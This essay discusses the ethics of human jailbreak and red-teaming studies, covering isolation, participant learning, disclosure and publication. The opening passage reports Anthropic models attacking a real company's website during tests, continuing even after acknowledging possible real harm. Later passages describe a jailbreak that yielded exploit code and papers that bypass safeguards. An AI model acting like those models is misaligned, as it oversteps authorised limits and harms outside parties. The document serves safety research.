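Anthropic discovered in 2026 that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

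Relying on the agent to notice the mistake would be unwise. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also found that the models had never abandoned their assigned exercises and had sometimes tried to stop.

Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for similar problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case where a model broke out of the company's isolated test environment to reach outside systems. Anthropic did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of any outside system.

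The models that attacked real systems did so without anyone trying to make them misbehave. Participants in a jailbreak study do try, so every success on the open internet might harm a stranger. Researchers should give the agent copies of websites, invented accounts and no route to the internet. They also need to test the isolation before the first session, because the written description of the environment was falsely reassuring in the tests that reached real systems. For example, they can check that nothing inside the test environment can load an outside page.

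An automatic cut-off is a useful second barrier. Anthropic now uses a classifier that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This matters in a study with ordinary participants, who may not know when to stop because they may be unable to tell a real website from a copy. But a classifier can miss things, so a researcher should also watch the agent's network traffic during each session and have the authority to end it. If an action reaches a real site, the researchers should promptly tell the site's owner and their ethics board.

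## Whether taking part trains attackers

An isolated test environment protects strangers while a session lasts, but participants go home with whatever they learned in it. A study could therefore produce some of the attackers that safeguards exist to stop. This worry depends on five claims:

1. Participants get better at attacking AI systems.
2. The skill carries over to harmful uses.
3. Some participants would misuse it.
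4. Those people would not have learned it without the study.
5. The added harm outweighs the study's benefit.

If any one of these is false for a study, the objection to that study fails. An ethics board may think the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects stops it from considering whether taking part trains attackers, but the researchers still have to consider it.

### Whether participants get better

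The most direct observation comes from the Korean study of university stereotypes, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Most participants had little success at first, but once they had obtained one harmful reply, their attacks became more sophisticated and succeeded more often. One said they "got the hang of it" as they went along. The researchers helped participants by giving them sample prompts to adapt.

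This is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. A participant who learned nothing, and whose attacks always had a 60% chance of working, would still go from a success rate of zero before the first success to about 60% afterwards, because every attempt before the first success is a failure by definition. Participants also made only 4.1 attempts each on average and judged their own successes, and the study had no control group. The growing sophistication is stronger evidence, and 45 minutes of practice probably taught people something. But these results don't show how much they learned or whether they remembered it a week later.

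A proper test would randomly assign novices to practise attacks, to use a chatbot for ordinary work, or to spend the same time reading about jailbreaks online. Everyone would then attack a model and a topic that nobody had practised on, and graders who didn't know which group each person was in would score the results. The researchers would repeat the test a month later. The reading group would show what people could have learned without the study. The researchers would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50%. The test would train people too, so they should be asked to extract a harmless secret.

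Participants can also learn things other than skill. If one finds a prompt that works, the researchers can report it so that the developer fixes the flaw. But a participant may leave knowing only that safeguards fail if you keep trying, which no developer can fix. Ford and Allen (2008) make a similar point in *Malware teaching considered harmful?* about courses in which students write computer viruses. They think writing one teaches very little except how simple it is. That could be the most useful lesson for someone with bad intentions who had assumed it was hard. A third of the participants in the fake-news experiment were astonished that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, so they evidently hadn't known this.

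### From a jailbreak to real harm

Someone who can get a chatbot to insult people can't necessarily get it to explain something dangerous, and a dangerous explanation only matters if the person can use it. The closest evidence on whether novices can use one comes from two biology trials published in 2026, which measured how much AI helped with biology tasks but didn't train anyone to attack AI safeguards.

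Hong and colleagues ran theirs in a laboratory in Massachusetts over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their 153 novices worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI made no detectable difference to the main measure, which was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

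The models ran without their usual filters, so the trial comes close to showing what a perfectly trained jailbreaker would have gained from them, which wasn't much. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

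The forecasts were far from the actual results. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Anyone estimating how dangerous a newly trained novice might be will probably make similar mistakes.

The trial had good precautions besides its IRB approval. Participants completed safety training online and in person before they began. The virus and bacteria they handled don't cause disease, and the tasks never formed one complete procedure. The rules also barred participants from studying the techniques outside the sessions.

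Even so, participants learned something from the trial. Ninety-five of the 153 novices grew human cells to the required standard. Biology students learn this ordinary skill every year, so it's hard to object to novices learning it. But comparing the groups can't show how much people learned from taking part, because both groups took part.

The other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 57 participants answered questions and solved problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four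 sets of questions that experts had also answered.

The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. If that is right, a would-be attacker in 2025 hardly needed training. But the figure comes from using a language model to search participants' written comments for complaints about safeguards, so anyone who didn't mention safeguards counted as having no difficulty. The search also found AI refusals in the comments of 22% of participants working *without* AI, so it can't have been very accurate. Some participants were expert red-teamers, who presumably knew how to handle a refusal. Participants could also choose from several models, so one model's refusal didn't matter much if another would answer.

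The paper's ethics section covers privacy and confidentiality but doesn't mention a review board. The researchers required participants to agree not to share the questions.

The two trials' findings conflict less than their headline numbers do, because answering a question about a laboratory technique is much easier than carrying it out. AI helped a lot when people only had to give an answer, and much less when they needed steady hands and had to notice what was going wrong. A jailbreaker's skill should therefore carry over most easily to harms made of text or software, such as scams and harassment, and least to weapons that somebody has to build. However, both trials used models from 2025, and better models may have narrowed the gap.

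Neither result rules out a benefit from training. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Hong and colleagues suspect the same of their own participants. A jailbreak study that makes people better at questioning a chatbot might make them more capable even if they never attack a safeguard again.

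### Students who learned to write viruses

For more than 20 years, universities have dealt with the objection that teaching people to attack systems trains attackers. In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write viruses and other malicious software. Its teacher, John Aycock, thought that computer professionals who want to stop viruses need to be able to write one, according to Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003), which strongly disagreed.

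Most of the anti-virus industry opposed the course. More than 160 of its members signed a public letter against it. A consultant at the security company Sophos told Times Higher Education that everybody in the field thought the course was "an appalling idea", and that 80,000 viruses already existed and nobody needed more to escape from universities. Two groups of anti-virus professionals argued in eWeek that students could learn the same lessons from safe demonstration programs.

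The university went ahead but chose its students carefully. It admitted only its own fourth-year computer science students, according to eSecurity Planet's *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate*, and IT World Canada put the expected class at 16. Aycock's *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry* gives the admission rules for a sister course, which began in 2005. Undergraduates needed a grade average of at least 3.0 out of 4.0, and a committee assessed their one-page essays on why they wanted to take the course. Graduate students had an interview instead, and Aycock consulted their supervisors. Nobody could sit in, and he checked the identity of everyone who came to the lectures.

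Aycock and Barker (2004), in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, explain how they ran the virus course. They assumed that technical barriers would fail if people wanted to get round them, so they added others:

- Students spent roughly the first 10% of the course on law and another 10% on ethics before they could enter the laboratory. The guest speakers included a practising lawyer.
- They signed an agreement that the university's lawyers had written. They had time to show it to a lawyer of their own, and anyone who didn't want to sign could switch to another course without penalty.
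- They worked in pairs. A computer would start only when both partners had logged in, and both were responsible for whatever happened on it, so misconduct needed an accomplice.
- No phones, disks or other electronic devices could cross a line of tape on the laboratory floor, and the same rule applied to the teacher.
- Every malicious program had to contain something that stopped it from working outside the laboratory or after December 2003.

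This is far more than any jailbreak study has reported doing, though the students also learned far more than anyone can in an hour with a chatbot. Aycock and Barker admit that they hadn't measured whether the non-technical safeguards worked. Their plan for an escaped virus was also thin. It was mainly to investigate afterwards and try to reach someone at the anti-virus companies.

The little evidence about the students' later behaviour is reassuring. *Controversial course teaches spyware writing* (Gaudiano, 2006) reports that Aycock said he knew of no student who had misused what they learned. One former student, who was working at a research agency of the Canadian defence department, said that having written malicious software helped him judge whether his proposed solutions would work. Ford and Allen, who think such courses are a bad idea, also saw no sign of immediate damage from Aycock's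 classes or students. Their view carries more weight than Aycock's because, as critics, they had good reason to mention any incident.

But nobody seems to have followed the graduates systematically. People who release malicious software try to stay anonymous, so a former teacher would be unlikely to find out. There were also too few students to reveal a small risk. Even if the course had taught 80 people and someone could prove that none of them ever misused it, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 3.7%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 graduates with no misuse among them.

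A similar course at Sonoma State University in California provides even less evidence. Its teacher, George Ledin, had argued that students should program their own viruses and worms. No new malware escaped from the course, but Schneier notes in *Teaching Viruses and Worms* that nobody wrote a virus for a class project.

Representatives of McAfee and Sophos vowed never to hire Aycock's students, which could have made misuse more likely by closing off some of the best legal uses for what the students knew. Others in the industry were friendlier to the spyware course. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the head of one security company, who said he would rather hire engineers who already understood these things. The course is still in the university's calendar, and students need the department's consent to take it.

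Ford and Allen taught students at the Florida Institute of Technology about malicious software without having them write any. The students signed an ethics statement that forbade them to use their skills to write malware, then experimented with harmless programs that showed how real malware hides or spreads. Ford and Allen report good exam results and no known incidents. They concede that students might find writing a real virus exciting and so remember more, but they know of no study that measured this, and they don't think the benefit is worth the risk. Researchers should have to answer the same argument if they want participants to extract weapon instructions because a harmless secret would be less motivating.

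Calgary's record, however good, is weak evidence of how crowdworkers would behave, because its students gave their names, saw their teacher every week for a term and had a degree to lose. Somebody who joins a jailbreak study online for $15 has none of those reasons to behave well afterwards.

### Who would have learned anyway

Aycock's best argument for his courses was that would-be criminals didn't need them. He asked why a spammer would spend four years at university when four minutes with a search engine would turn up plenty of spamming software. The argument is even stronger for jailbreaks, which require no programming. Yu and colleagues found 448 of them on public forums before they recruited anyone. One of the Korean participants ignored the researchers' sample prompts and looked up techniques in published papers during the session. People can now also ask a general-purpose model to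 write the attacks, since software does this roughly as well as human contestants.

The first of two problems with this argument is that developers can also see jailbreaks posted on public forums, so those jailbreaks may soon stop working. The AI Security Leaderboard found no universal jailbreak in the latest Claude and GPT models, which suggests that copying old prompts has become less useful against the best-defended systems. If so, participants who learn to invent new jailbreaks gain something that a web search doesn't provide, and the argument from public availability weakens as safeguards improve.

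The other problem is that people who could learn to attack a chatbot often don't. Ford and Allen worry that students with new knowledge may be tempted to experiment, even without malicious intent. A participant who would never have thought to search for instructions might enjoy an hour of beating a chatbot and try it again at home. Researchers should therefore ask how many people *would* have learned without the study, which is fewer than *could* have.

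Still, Ford and Allen think the fear that students will go on to write viruses is probably the weakest objection to these courses, because it applies equally to any course that teaches the underlying skills. Much the same is true of recruiting people to attack AI safeguards. Nobody wants to ban classes on writing clear instructions for a chatbot, though they also make people somewhat better at manipulating one.

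### An example with numbers

Multiplying the claims together shows how much depends on each of them. The figures in this example are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a study and all of them learn a useful skill. One in 1,000 (0.1%) is inclined to misuse it, and 10% of those people couldn't have learned it elsewhere. The expected number of additional attackers is

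1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Ten studies of this size would together produce about one extra attacker. A study with 92 participants, like the fake-news experiment, would produce about 0.009 extra attackers, or one for every 110 such studies.

The inputs could easily be wrong. If 1% of participants were inclined to misuse the skill and half of them wouldn't have learned it otherwise, the same study would produce five additional attackers instead of 0.1. Anonymous online recruitment might raise the share of participants inclined to misuse the skill, since a study that offers practice at breaking safeguards may attract people who want it. But those people are also the most likely to have found a forum already, so as that share rises, the fraction of them who wouldn't have learned the skill otherwise should fall.

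Whether 0.1 attackers is too many depends on what one attacker might do:

| What the extra attacker does | Illustrative harm per attacker | Expected harm from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a chatbot's insults online | 20 people have a bad day | 2 people have a bad day |
| Runs a scam | $50,000 stolen | $5,000 stolen |
| Tries to build a weapon, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people | 10 deaths | 1 death |

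Nearly any useful finding about safeguards would justify the risk in the first row. The scam is a closer call, though a study that led a developer to fix a serious flaw could prevent much more than $5,000 of fraud. But a study whose expected harm includes someone's death needs an extraordinary justification, even though it would most likely produce no attackers. So a small expected number of attackers doesn't show that a study is acceptable without some idea of how much harm each could do.

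The last row is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that 10% of people who might try to build a weapon couldn't learn to jailbreak a chatbot without the study. Anyone able to carry out the laboratory work could surely search the web for jailbreaks, so the right figure may be far lower. At 0.1% instead of 10%, the expected toll falls to a hundredth of a death. That would still be a lot of expected harm for an experiment about novices if the researchers could have used a harmless target.

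The benefit to weigh against these harms is what the study adds beyond what researchers could learn from software, or from the same participants with a milder task. Most of the general value of safer chatbots doesn't belong in the comparison, because it doesn't depend on this study. The weapons version usually adds very little.

Doubling the number of participants doubles the expected number of attackers but shrinks the margin of error by only about 30%. If 200 people would be enough to answer the question, recruiting 1,000 creates five times the risk and adds precision the study doesn't need.

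### Reducing the risk

The most obvious protection is to give participants a harmless secret to extract. The study then produces no dangerous text, and participants get no practice at asking for it.

Getting a secret word out of a chatbot still trains participants, because the same approach may also get something worse out of it. Researchers can reduce this risk by building the safeguard themselves, so that whatever defeats it is less likely to work on a commercial product. However, they will also learn less about commercial products. This hardly matters if they are studying when novices give up, but it makes the method unsuitable for testing whether novices can beat a particular company's safeguards.

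Screening well is harder than Calgary's example suggests. Reading 1,000 essays is much more work than reading 16, and a dishonest applicant can write a good one. An even bigger obstacle is that bad intentions are rare. Suppose a questionnaire caught 80% of people inclined to misuse the skill and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate. If there were one such person among 1,000 applicants, it would wrongly flag about 50 others and still have a 20% chance of missing that person.

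That might be acceptable, because being turned away from a study does little harm if nobody tells the applicant they look like a criminal. In the example above, the questionnaire would cut the expected number of attackers from 0.1 to 0.02. But no such questionnaire seems to exist, and turning away unusual people would distort a study of how ordinary people behave. It would be better to use screening to limit who can apply. For a task with any serious potential for harm, researchers could recruit in person through a university or an employer and check people's identities, as Aycock did at the classroom door. Because this reduces participants' privacy, the researchers would have to store the names separately from the transcripts, so that they could follow up a serious incident without keeping a list of who typed what.

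Asking participants to sign a promise not to reuse the attacks takes almost no effort and is worth doing. Students at Calgary who broke the laboratory rules failed the course, but crowdworkers face no comparable penalty, so a promise will mostly influence people who would have behaved well anyway. It could still stop someone who hadn't realised that trying the attacks at home was a problem.

Researchers can limit how much participants learn by withholding feedback. Software can score each attempt without telling participants whether it worked. If people improve mainly after a first success, as the Korean participants appeared to, those who never learn of a success should improve less. *LLM Novice Uplift* similarly suggests that a visible refusal may prompt determined misusers to look for a workaround, while a plausible but wrong answer can lead them to pursue something that won't work. The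 paper reports this as an impression and didn't test it.

Hiding the chatbot's replies only works for single-message attacks, because participants can't hold a conversation without seeing them. It would also ruin a study of how people react to success, but such a study could end each session at the first success instead. The participant would still know that one attempt had worked but would have no chance to practise variations, and the researchers would lose only the later attempts.

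Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures in a jailbreak study. The randomised experiment on learning could test one of them at little extra cost by splitting the practice group in two and hiding the results from one half. If that half did no better a month later than people who had used a chatbot for ordinary work, researchers would have a cheap way to collect attacks without training many attackers.

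## What to publish

Even if participants learn very little from a study, publishing it can help attackers, because anyone can copy a working prompt from the paper in seconds. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by publishing only some of what they collected.

### What researchers can release separately

A jailbreak study produces at least six kinds of material:

| Material | Who gains from it | Who could misuse it | What participants should have agreed to |
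|---|---|---|---|
| The finding, such as that novices often succeed | The public, regulators and developers | Almost nobody | Taking part |
| Success rates | Anyone comparing models or safeguards | Attackers looking for the weakest product | Taking part |
| General strategies | Developers and other researchers | Attackers who can turn an idea into a prompt | Analysis of their attempts |
| Exact prompts | Developers, and researchers testing other models | Anyone who can copy text | Publication of their words |
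| Harmful outputs | Researchers checking how the team graded replies | Anyone who wants the content | Publication of text they asked for |
| Full transcripts | Researchers studying how people attack | All of these people, and anyone trying to identify a participant | Publication of the whole session |

Researchers should nearly always publish the finding. A few people may learn from it that persistence works, but withholding it would leave everyone else trusting safeguards that fail. Success rates are almost as safe to publish, although a ranking of named products shows attackers which one is weakest.

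General strategies are the hardest to judge, because a description can be anything from a phrase to step-by-step instructions. A paragraph that once gave readers only a rough idea may now be enough for a language model to write the prompts. Before publishing, researchers could give the description to a colleague who hasn't seen the data and see whether the colleague can use it with a language model to defeat a test copy of the safeguard. If so, the description reveals about as much as the prompts would.

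A prompt may stop working when the developer updates the model, but accurate instructions for a weapon are just as useful after the update. So for a dangerous topic, the outputs are the worst thing to release, and there is rarely a good reason to publish them. For a topic like rude jokes, the outputs hardly matter, and the prompt is the greater risk because someone might adapt it to get something worse.

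Failed attempts aren't automatically safe to publish either. Software can turn them into working ones, as it did with hundreds from the fake-news experiment.

### Full and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have argued for decades about what to do when they find a flaw in someone else's software. *Full disclosure* means publishing all the details, often including code that exploits the flaw, without waiting for the makers to fix it. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the makers privately and giving them time to fix it before publishing.

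Full disclosure gained support in the 1990s because companies often ignored private reports. Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, let researchers tell everyone at once. Supporters argued that criminals might already know about a flaw, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that companies fix embarrassing problems faster. Opponents replied that most attackers can't find flaws on their own, so publishing an exploit gives them a working attack before users can install a fix. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

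Coordinated disclosure with a deadline became the usual compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline keeps the main benefit of full disclosure, which is that a company has a reason to hurry when it knows the details will come out.

Yu and colleagues followed the coordinated approach when they told the developers about their jailbreaks. This approach is a good default for other jailbreak studies, but several of its assumptions hold less well for chatbots than for ordinary software.

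### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A software flaw usually has an identifiable cause in the code, and correcting the code removes it. A jailbreak typically exploits something the model learned in training, so a developer may block one version while many variations still work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch, and that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A researcher who waits for a complete fix before publishing may therefore never publish.

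Partial fixes are possible, though. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, to stop one reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A developer who gets a report has to decide how much inconvenience to accept for a fix, a decision that software patches require less often.

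Ordinary users also gain less from the details of a jailbreak than from those of a software vulnerability. Someone who runs a web server can switch off a vulnerable feature while waiting for a patch, but a chatbot user can't do anything comparable and is seldom the person the jailbreak endangers. One of the best arguments for full disclosure therefore doesn't apply. The argument that disclosure puts pressure on companies still holds, but researchers can do that without publishing the prompt. They can announce when they reported the jailbreak, roughly what it unlocks, and that the company hasn't responded.

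Another difference is that one jailbreak may work on models from several companies, as some of the attacks in the Gray Swan contest did. If researchers told only the company whose model they studied, the others would be exposed when the paper came out. But telling more companies makes a leak more likely. Researchers could first tell the companies whose models they have reason to think are vulnerable to the jailbreak, and give them all the same deadline.

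Models with downloadable weights are a harder case. A company that runs its own chatbot can add a filter for every user in one day, but it can't add one to copies that other people have already downloaded. Waiting 90 days to publish helps the developer improve the next version, but the old copies stay vulnerable for as long as anyone keeps them. If the topic is dangerous, researchers should indefinitely withhold any prompt that works on such a model.

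Jailbreaks also tend to stop working as companies replace their models, so delaying publication is an easy way to reduce the risk of misuse. But researchers can't assume that a prompt no longer works. They should ask the developer to retest it shortly before publication, since testing it on the live product themselves may break the company's terms.

### How one report took a model offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both were offline for every customer three days later.

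Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week (Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration then demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

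On the evening of June 12, the government imposed export controls, which restrict foreign access to a technology, on Anthropic's Fable 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

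The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable began to return the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every other model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. This supports Anthropic's case somewhat, but strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

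The episode is weak evidence about the dangers of publishing, because the trouble began with a report to officials, not a published prompt. But it shows that a finding can have large effects even if no criminal uses it. Customers around the world lost access to a product for more than two weeks, and some of their harmless requests now fail because of the fix. An ethics review that counted only misuse would have missed these harms. Those harms aren't a good argument for keeping quiet, since the report also got the vulnerability fixed.

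The most useful precaution is to include a severity assessment in the report to the developer. A team that finds a jailbreak should check whether a web search or a weaker model gives the same result, and state the answer in the report's first paragraph. The team should also expect the report to reach people beyond the developer. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling officials. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so a university team that writes only to Anthropic may also end up informing a government agency. Participants should know this before they agree to take part, particularly if the report would include their transcripts.

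### Rating a jailbreak

After the shutdown, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets 0 overall, whatever its other scores.

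Publication directly affects the fourth rating, ease of access. A technique scores zero if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. It gets full marks if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be.

Studies of ordinary participants can measure how easy a jailbreak is to find. If 20 out of 90 novices independently discover the same approach, plenty of other people will too, so keeping it secret achieves little and the team should tell the developer immediately. If only one participant finds it, after 200 attempts, secrecy is much more useful. Researchers can publish these numbers without describing the approach.

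The scale is a draft by a company with a stake in the ratings, and it omits scams and most other harms that a jailbreak study might involve. Researchers can still use the four questions as a checklist, and the first is the most important.

### What researchers have released

Several teams have published nearly everything. Yu and colleagues released their participants' prompts, ChatGPT's responses and the graders' labels. This was defensible because the topic was mild and the team had told the developers. The participants had agreed to be recorded anonymously, which isn't the same as agreeing to publication, though the consent form may have covered both.

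Ganguli and colleagues released the transcripts of their crowdworkers' attacks on Anthropic's models. Few researchers could have paid hundreds of people to produce such a collection, so others gained a lot from it. The public couldn't use Anthropic's models at the time, which made the attacks less immediately useful to criminals. A company that released a similar collection of attacks on its current product would take a much bigger risk.

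Li and colleagues released attack data from experienced professionals, who in their study often defeated defences that had withstood automated attacks. This made the data valuable to anyone building a better defence, but probably also more useful to an attacker than a novice's prompts would be. Because the professionals' skill strengthens the arguments both for and against publishing, a team with such data has to base its decision on how harmful the requests were and whether the defences protect a product that people use.

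More recent studies have held material back. Feffer and colleagues will share their simulated attacks and the models' responses only on request, with researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. They promise to notify the developers of the five main target models before any release. Their paper includes shortened examples of harmful output that stop before the dangerous steps. They argue that their attack method and the original instructions were already public, so the paper gives attackers little beyond the general finding about how instructions matter. This sensible arrangement lets the developers see the data without giving them a veto over the results.

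Withholding prompts achieves less if a team releases a tool that can write more of them. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an automated study of three leading models, withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals. It released the conversation logs and the language model that wrote the attacks, which had succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations. Running that model takes expensive hardware, but anyone who has it can generate as many new prompts as they like, so the withheld prompts were arguably less dangerous than what was released.

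Hong and colleagues went further than any of these teams by leaving the decision to publish the laboratory trial to an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication. This fills a gap in ethics review, because an IRB may feel unable to consider what readers will do with the results, and few IRB members could judge whether a detail about making viruses is dangerous.

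The board's membership is also a concern, because two of the trial's funders had a seat each. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models in the trial. The published result, that AI had no detectable effect on the main measure, was fairly comfortable for those companies. Nothing suggests that the board would have suppressed a worse one, and the researchers had registered the trial publicly in advance, so people could have noticed if the results never appeared. But a board that can stop publication shouldn't include anyone whose business depends on the outcome, and funders can give advice without having a seat.

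Instead of a whole board, a smaller study could have two outside specialists read the draft, one who knows the dangerous subject and one who knows about jailbreaks. The team should agree with them beforehand on what would justify removing something, and let them remove only operational details. Otherwise a reviewer could call an embarrassing success rate a security risk and have it removed.

### Whether researchers report the bypasses they use

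*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 68% contained some kind of ethics statement, but only 37% had a separate section for it. Although 57% acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, only 15% reported a concrete step to help prevent this, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

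Nine of the papers (17%) described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none explicitly mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. The one paper whose authors discovered a new software vulnerability did say that they had disclosed it. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers treat bypassing safeguards as a normal by-product of building such tools rather than as a flaw that someone might want to fix.

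That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Some teams may have contacted the provider without mentioning it in the paper. Others may have used a trick the provider had known about for years, so a report would have wasted everyone's time. These papers are also about agents that attack computers, so the figures don't show how often jailbreak researchers report what they find, as Yu and colleagues did.

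The review also found that 91% of the papers described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. These precautions don't protect against someone who downloads the agent later. Half of the papers came with public code or included the attack prompts in the text. Jailbreak researchers can easily overlook this risk too, because an ethics statement can describe a content warning, an IRB approval and a $15 gift card without mentioning readers.

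### What conferences require

Conferences have an advantage over IRBs here because they see the finished paper and can refuse to publish it. Happe and Cito also compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics.

USENIX Security has the strictest rules. Every paper needs an ethics section that identifies who has a stake in the research, weighs the possible harms, and explains the decision to go ahead. The section must also list either what the researchers did to reduce the risks or the risks that remain. The conference accepted the paper on the fake-news experiment in 2024 with a one-paragraph ethics statement that would probably fall short today.

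The other conferences ask for less:

- IEEE S&P, which had accepted the paper on flawed Linux patches, also requires an ethics section from everyone, but most of its other requirements depend on the research.
- ACM CCS asks for ethics reporting only where it applies, and then refers authors to USENIX's requirements.
- NDSS expects authors to anticipate and address the negative consequences of both doing the research and publishing it.
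- EuroS&P and ACM AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance, although EuroS&P does expect a comparison of benefits and harms.

Several of the conferences require or encourage coordinated disclosure when researchers find a vulnerability. Authors could argue that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, since it may not involve a coding error. Happe and Cito recommend that researchers disclose jailbreaks to the model's provider as they would other vulnerabilities. Conferences could remove the doubt by naming jailbreaks in their rules.

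Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any. A reviewer could instead ask which files the team will release, who can download them, and when the developers heard about the jailbreak. Vague answers are easy to spot. Happe and Cito also want authors to discuss how better models might change the risks. Only two of the 54 papers mentioned that future models could make their work easier to misuse.

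### Reproducibility without the prompts

The main argument for releasing everything is that other researchers can then check the work. Which materials they need depends on what they want to check.

Someone has to read the graded replies to find out whether the graders were fair. A few independent researchers could do this without a public release by regrading a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. The paper could then report how often they agreed with the original grades.

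To check a study's claims about how novices behave, other researchers would have to recruit new novices. They would need the recruitment notice, instructions, pay, time limit, scoring rules and exact model version, all of which are usually safe to publish. The original participants' prompts would be of little use, since the new participants have to write their own. Feffer and colleagues argue that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions used to produce it. If the exact wording is too risky to print, they suggest describing its main features, such as its length and whether it included examples.

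Exact prompts are most useful for checking whether a particular attack works, but they often aren't enough. A company may have changed or retired the model by the time anyone tries them, so a prompt can fail even if the original claim was true. Researchers who want a result that others can check for years should use a model with downloadable weights and have it guard a harmless secret. They could then publish every prompt with much less risk.

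Restricting access to data has drawbacks. A team may ignore requests or favour its friends, and its members eventually change jobs. Researchers outside well-known universities will find it harder to get access. A data archive with written criteria and a deadline for replying would be fairer than requiring people to email an author. But someone who only wants to check the main result of a behavioural study probably doesn't need a working prompt for a dangerous request.

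### Participants' privacy, credit and withdrawal

Participants can't know before a session what they will type. Researchers should therefore wait until after the session, when participants can reread their transcripts, to ask for permission to publish them. This permission should be separate from consent to take part. A participant might allow the team to analyse a transcript but not to share it, or to share it only with approved researchers. Payment shouldn't depend on the answer. People whose transcripts are most embarrassing will probably refuse most often, so the paper should report how many refused.

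A transcript can identify a participant even after names are removed. The Korean participants put their own experiences of discrimination into their attacks, and an acquaintance might recognise such a story. Background details can identify people too. The fake-news experiment recorded each participant's gender, age group and self-rated knowledge, and only 33 of its 92 participants were over 25, so some combinations of answers may have belonged to only one person. Recruitment by word of mouth makes participants easier to identify, because friends know who took part.

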